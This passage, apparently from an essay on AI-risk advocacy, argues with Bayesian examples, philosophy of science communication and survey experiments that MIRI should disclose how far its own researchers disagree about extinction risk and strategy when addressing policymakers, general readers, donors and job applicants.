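| Seven agree and three disagree | 16 | 64% |
| Two leaders speak for ten people | 4 | 31% |
| The institute hired all ten because they agreed | 1 | 10% |

The third row exaggerates what two leaders would add if, like Yudkowsky and Soares, they have worked together for years, because their judgments are not independent. The second row may exaggerate the effect of hidden dissent at MIRI, because the doubters there do not seem to reject the claim outright. For example, a senator who started at 10 per cent should still become more worried on hearing that a researcher puts the danger at 66 per cent.

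It is also unclear whether senators care how many people at MIRI agree with its position. Nobody is impressed to hear that everyone at an anti-whaling charity opposes whaling. A senator who treats MIRI as a single voice will not be misled much by staff members' hidden doubts, because she never assumed that many people had reached the same conclusion independently. One reader on LessWrong told MIRI that the public already attributes its beliefs to one man, Yudkowsky, and that the public is largely correct.

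*The Problem*, though, attributes its forecast to "MIRI's research scientists", which invites readers to consider how many people share the view. The premise that audiences treat unity as evidence is more plausible for a document like that than for a book credited to two people.

### What hiring and departures do to the evidence

MIRI wanted its first few communications hires to be "aligned with MIRI's perspective". This is sensible for a campaign, but it makes the staff's agreement weaker evidence. If an institute hires only people who accept a claim, its staff will accept it whether or not it is true, so their agreement should leave the senator at the 10 per cent she started with.

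The recruits' opinions are still some evidence, because they formed them before they were hired. But the useful figure is the share of qualified people who examined the arguments and found them convincing. If 1,000 people examined them, the institute could fill ten posts with believers whether 50 or 900 were convinced. The staff page would look the same in both cases, although 900 would be much better evidence for the claim.

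MIRI's stated requirement applied to communications staff, and it may have chosen its researchers differently. But researchers who think MIRI's arguments are weak are unlikely to apply.

Departures can also produce agreement. Imagine that six of an institute's twelve independent researchers accept the claim and six reject it. Their judgments cancel out, so the senator should stay at 10 per cent. Then the six doubters leave, though nobody has found new evidence or changed their mind. The remaining six are unanimous, and a newcomer who mistakes them for the whole sample will multiply her odds by 64 and arrive at 88 per cent.

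Not everyone who leaves MIRI doubts its position, and outsiders can't correct for departures without knowing who left and what they thought. MIRI could help by including former staff in any poll of its researchers' credences and by asking new researchers for theirs before they start work.

### When some visible dissent makes agreement more convincing

Admitting to some dissent does not necessarily weaken an organization's case. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a consensus with a few dissenters can be stronger evidence than unanimity. He considers a layperson who can't assess a theory herself and knows only how many experts accept it. Experts who judge for themselves make mistakes, so a few of them will probably reject even a true theory. But if most experts accept a theory and the rest copy them, nearly everyone will accept it whether it is true or not. Perfect agreement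 is therefore a reason to suspect copying, which Dellsén calls "Groupthink".

In his example, the layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept the theory. She gives groupthink a 1 per cent chance. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. If the theory is true, about 95 of the 100 should accept it. The chance of exactly 95 is about 18 per cent, but the chance of all 100 is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 per cent.

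Unanimity among independent experts is so unlikely that groupthink becomes a serious alternative explanation, even though its initial probability was only 1 per cent. Suppose groupthink would produce perfect agreement half the time, an invented figure. The chance of unanimity through groupthink is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent, whether the theory is true or false. The chance of unanimity through independent judgment is nearly 0.6 per cent if the theory is true and almost zero if it is false. Unanimity is therefore only about twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. The agreement of the last 49 experts would raise the layperson's confidence no more than one of the ten researchers raised the senator's.

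With Dellsén's figures, the theory gets the most support when 95 of 100 experts accept it. When all 100 accept it, it gets about as much support as when 86 do.

Unanimity in an institute as small as MIRI is not suspicious in itself, because ten independent experts who were each 90 per cent likely to accept a true theory would all accept it about 35 per cent of the time. But selective hiring also produces agreement whether or not the theory is true, and someone who has read MIRI's hiring criteria should give that explanation much more than a 1 per cent chance. Dellsén also limits his argument to subjects on which experts could well be wrong because evidence is scarce or the theory is speculative, and forecasts about superintelligence fit that description.

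So MIRI might persuade more people by disclosing that a few of its researchers have doubts. But this argument applies only if the doubters are a small minority. If half of its researchers had serious doubts, disclosing this would rightly weaken its case.

*Should We Aim for Consensus?* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves that deliberation. Demanding near unanimity from scientists damages both their deliberation and its transparency. The paper recommends a version of Gilbert's joint acceptance in which the members' agreement includes the procedure. MIRI could follow this by saying that its leaders are nearly certain and that some colleagues argued for lower odds, and by explaining why the leaders were not convinced.

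### The case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, honest, sincere or transparent. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor 2023) sets out his argument before rejecting it. John argues that a layperson who believes what a scientific institution tells her assumes that the institution is working properly, and so reports only claims that meet scientific standards. She also assumes that she should accept claims that meet those standards. People who deny climate change usually accept the standards but think the institutions are not working properly.

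John worries that many people misunderstand how a properly working institution operates. They may think dogmatism is always bad in science, for example, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until someone has gathered enough evidence. If they see how scientists really work, they may lose trust in an institution that deserves it. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, gives the example of climate scientists' emails that became public in 2009. One scientist wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a series of temperatures. The emails looked terrible to outsiders, but Moore says they contained nothing like fraud.

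The same could happen to MIRI. A senator who hears one researcher put the risk at 66 per cent and another at 98 might decide that nobody there knows what they are talking about, and dismiss a danger that both think is likely. If the danger is real, openness will have made her beliefs less accurate. John thinks experts may "well-lead" such an audience, the opposite of misleading it. For instance, they could state a spuriously precise figure if it would convince people of something true and a hedged figure would not.

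This is a good reason not to treat openness as valuable regardless of its effects. But it is a poor defence for MIRI, mainly because experts can lead people to the truth only if they have found it. If MIRI's leaders are wrong, a display of unity will only spread their mistake. John's main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports the consensus of a large scientific field. MIRI, by contrast, is forecasting something that has never happened, and well-informed critics dispute its reasoning.

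Moore adds that exchanges between experts and outsiders can lead to better science, and gives the example of AIDS activists who challenged scientists' ideas about how to run clinical trials. Duleba wanted technical critics to hold MIRI to a high standard. Critics could do this better if they knew which steps of the argument MIRI's own researchers find least convincing.

Moore points out that well-leading also has to stay secret, because it stops working once the audience knows about it. MIRI would lose a lot if anyone found out, because its strategy relies on keeping its reputation "as straight shooters", even if its bluntness gets it "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

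Another difficulty is that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker. Figdor argues that audiences choose between institutions that compete for their belief. A senator hears from MIRI, AI companies and academics who disagree with both. To decide which of them to rely on, she needs to know how many people in each group agree with its claims.

Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position. But even John thinks experts should avoid "wishful speaking", which suggests saying something because one would like people to believe it. An institute would be doing this if it presented its researchers' 70 per cent confidence as near certainty because legislators respond better to it.

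### How audiences react to disagreement

Experts are not always good judges of what other people can handle. Moore begins his reply to John with a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of American doctors said they would prefer not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Experiments are a better guide than such hunches, though none of those described below tested an advocacy group.

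In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The message corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47), a moderate effect. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change much less, by between 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations, and did not directly increase their support for public action. People do treat expert agreement as evidence, but it changes their views far less than the senator's arithmetic implies.

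In a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. This finding is the best evidence that disclosing internal disagreement could hurt MIRI's campaign.

How an organization discloses its doubts may also matter. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They gave people a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words instead of numbers. If this holds for disagreement, "between 60 and 98 per cent" would reduce trust in MIRI less than "our researchers disagree".

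The evidence on groups that decide by vote is mixed. Outsiders who learn that a decision was not unanimous tend to infer that power in the group is shared more equally, and they think better of how it decides. But in The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, a researcher who studied international courts with Øyvind Stiansen says he found good reasons for judges to keep their disagreements private. He also says publishing them has a benefit, because a majority that expects a public challenge has to sharpen its arguments.

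*Lying increases trust in science* suggests that being open about good news raises trust and being open about bad news lowers it, because many people wrongly expect science to be infallible. The paper calls this a serious problem and recommends teaching people what science is like rather than hiding the bad news. Disagreement among MIRI's researchers is bad news to people who expect them to agree.

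These results apply only partly to MIRI. Climate science is a large field that participants had already heard of, whereas many people would expect a campaign group's staff to agree with its campaign. Participants usually read a short text and answered at once, but a legislator may deal with MIRI for years, and its opponents will tell her about any dissent it has hidden.

The experiments also measured trust and support, which are different from accuracy. If a senator has overestimated how many researchers are nearly certain, her trust should fall when she learns the truth. The Aklin and Urpelainen result shows that disclosure can hurt a campaign, but that does not make disclosure wrong.

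### The American tax rule

A U.S. Treasury regulation on tax exemption looks relevant. Under it, an organization that advocates a viewpoint can qualify as educational if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinion, but not if it mainly presents unsupported opinion.

Courts have found the "full and fair exposition" test hard to apply. In *Big Mama Rag v. United States* (1980), the tax authorities had refused a tax exemption to a feminist newspaper, partly because they considered it too doctrinaire. A federal appeals court ruled for the newspaper and held that the test was unconstitutionally vague. Three years later, in *National Alliance v. United States*, the same court denied an exemption to a white supremacist group, saying its material could not count as educational under any reasonable definition.

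The Internal Revenue Service then published a more specific test in 1986, which looks at how an organization argues rather than what it argues for. Four things count against it:

- a significant part of its material presents viewpoints without factual support;
- it distorts the facts it does use;
- it makes substantial use of inflammatory and disparaging language, and relies more on strong feeling than on objective evaluation;
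- it does not try to help its audience understand the subject, because it ignores what they already know.

The US Tax Court upheld this test in 1994.

None of the four points requires an organization to say whether its staff agree. A group could pass with one-sided pamphlets as long as their facts were accurate. The government also has constitutional reasons to avoid judging what advocates say, but these reasons don't apply to a senator or donor deciding whom to believe.

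The rule may not apply to MIRI. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers scientific and charitable purposes as well as educational ones, so a research institute does not have to qualify as educational.

Still, the regulation's aim of leaving people able to form their own opinion is worth borrowing. If an organization asks readers to rely on its expertise because they can't check its arguments, how much its experts disagree is one of the relevant facts.

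### Policymakers

MIRI owes policymakers the most detail because they could act on its advice by halting an industry. Even if every staff member's estimate of the risk from AI is high enough to justify a halt, a senator needs to know how much the estimates vary to decide how much to sacrifice for it. A country might accept slower growth if the risk is 60 per cent, but accept a chance of war only if it is 98 per cent.

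She also needs to know whether MIRI's people agree on what a halt is for, since some want time for alignment research and others want to make people smarter first.

*On Masks and Masking* describes what can go wrong when experts leave out their disagreements. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some worried that people would stop following recommendations if they heard that the risks to certain groups were small. This worry led to an overemphasis on the risks to children, and with that to school closures. Hiding scientific disagreement in such cases can deny decision-makers information they need to judge which risks are reasonable.

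MIRI should therefore tell policymakers about the disagreement in the briefing itself, without waiting to be asked. Two sentences would be enough, as in this example with invented figures: "Everyone on our research team supports a halt. When we asked how likely it is that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, their answers ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with a median of 90." Bourgon summarized the poll on AGI's arrival in much the same way.

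A range should come with the number of people who answered, because one outlier can make a group that mostly agrees look divided. In a team of ten, colleagues may also be able to guess who gave the lowest answer. MIRI could protect that person by reporting how many answers fell in each broad band, such as 50 to 75 per cent.

Numbers also leave out reasons. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that scientists who have not reached a consensus should not simply report the majority view, because this can hide the justifications and lines of evidence behind it. Two researchers might both say 70 per cent, one because she has some hope for alignment and the other because he doubts that a misaligned AI could defeat humanity. Progress in alignment would reassure only the first. A senator's staff could learn these reasons from short signed statements, if some of the researchers were willing to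 write them.

### General readers

Someone who buys the book or visits the website has much less power, but MIRI's strategy includes asking these readers to vote with AI risk in mind and to talk to their friends and family about it. They should be able to tell whose view they are reading, though they don't need a poll of the staff.

One line where "we" first appears would be enough to disclose the disagreement, such as "'We' here means MIRI's leaders, and some of our colleagues think the danger is smaller." The book's online supplement is a good place for technical objections, but not for anything that affects how much confidence readers should have in the main claim.

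A MIRI staff member wrote in 2024 that drafts then in progress cited experts with a lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky's. Readers can learn from such citations that experts in the field disagree, but not that people at MIRI do.

Most people will hear about MIRI from somebody else. Figdor notes that the public gets most of its information about science from news organizations. Moore thinks people rarely judge experts directly and instead rely on "trust proxies", such as journalists, elected representatives and social movements, who have looked into the matter for them. MIRI can therefore reach many readers by giving reporters the same range it gives senators. This also reduces John's problem, since a reporter who covers AI is less likely than a casual reader to mistake ordinary disagreement for incompetence.

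### Donors

Donors have to choose between MIRI and other uses of their money, so the disagreement that matters most to them is about strategy. They would want to know about Thiergart's dissent and Bourgon's low hopes for policy work.

MIRI's May strategy announced its first fundraiser in five years, but left it to the January update to mention that colleagues disagree about the strategy and to link to what they wrote. Someone who gives millions can ask for a meeting and question the staff, but someone who gives $100 can't, so the appeal itself should mention the disagreement and include the link.

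Some donors might be put off, but others would prefer an organization that admits its plan is a long shot and publishes an objection from its own research manager.

### Job applicants

Applicants may give up another career to join MIRI, and they will have to follow its rules. They need to know how much of its view they must share, and whether they may say so if they later change their minds. MIRI invited people who communicate well and "really" understand the risk to work there. A writer who understands the arguments and puts the danger at 40 per cent can't tell from that invitation whether to apply.

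A job applicant is owed a frank answer about internal disagreement before she accepts an offer. She should also be able to talk privately with a staff member who disagrees with the leaders, and should see a written assurance that she may decline to write sentences she doesn't believe. None of this has to be public. These steps would also help MIRI, because applicants with doubts are more likely to join if they know they may keep them, and agreement among staff is better evidence when the institute employs some doubters.

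### Whether disclosure helps opponents

The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that his colleagues disagree freely about trade agreements in seminars but hide their doubts in public because they don't want to give "ammunition to the barbarians". MIRI has richer opponents than economists do, and an AI company could quote the lowest figure in a published range at every hearing without mentioning the median.

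This would sometimes work, and MIRI would lose some arguments that it deserved to win. But opponents can also use dissent that an organization has tried to hide, and they can then accuse it of concealment too. The climate scientists' emails did so much damage partly because they seemed to show people evading requests for information. If MIRI itself publishes the range of views among its staff, it can explain the disagreement and say that everyone supports a halt, if that is true, whereas a leaked message from an unhappy employee would lack that context.

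MIRI can also fall back on its demand for a shutdown, which its governance team's reasoning would justify even if the risk were only 10 per cent. A campaign that would fail if people knew what its experts think relies on a false impression. That might be excusable if MIRI were certain to be right and had no other way to prevent a catastrophe, but its audiences are trying to find out whether it is right.

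### Whether it is enough that people could look it up

MIRI could also answer that it has hidden nothing. Stewart gave his odds on a podcast, Harms has written essays, and Thiergart's objection is in a footnote that anyone can read.

Metzen's *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* distinguishes three senses of transparency: disclosing information, making sure the public can get at it, and also giving people ways to criticize what they find. She is writing about the values behind scientific advice, but the distinction applies to opinions too. A remark two hours into a podcast has been disclosed, but a senator's adviser with an afternoon to prepare for a meeting is unlikely to find it.

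An adviser could not work out the range of opinion at MIRI even with a month to research it, because too few figures are public and they come from different questions. Only MIRI can easily collect comparable answers from all its staff, and a short anonymous survey would be enough.
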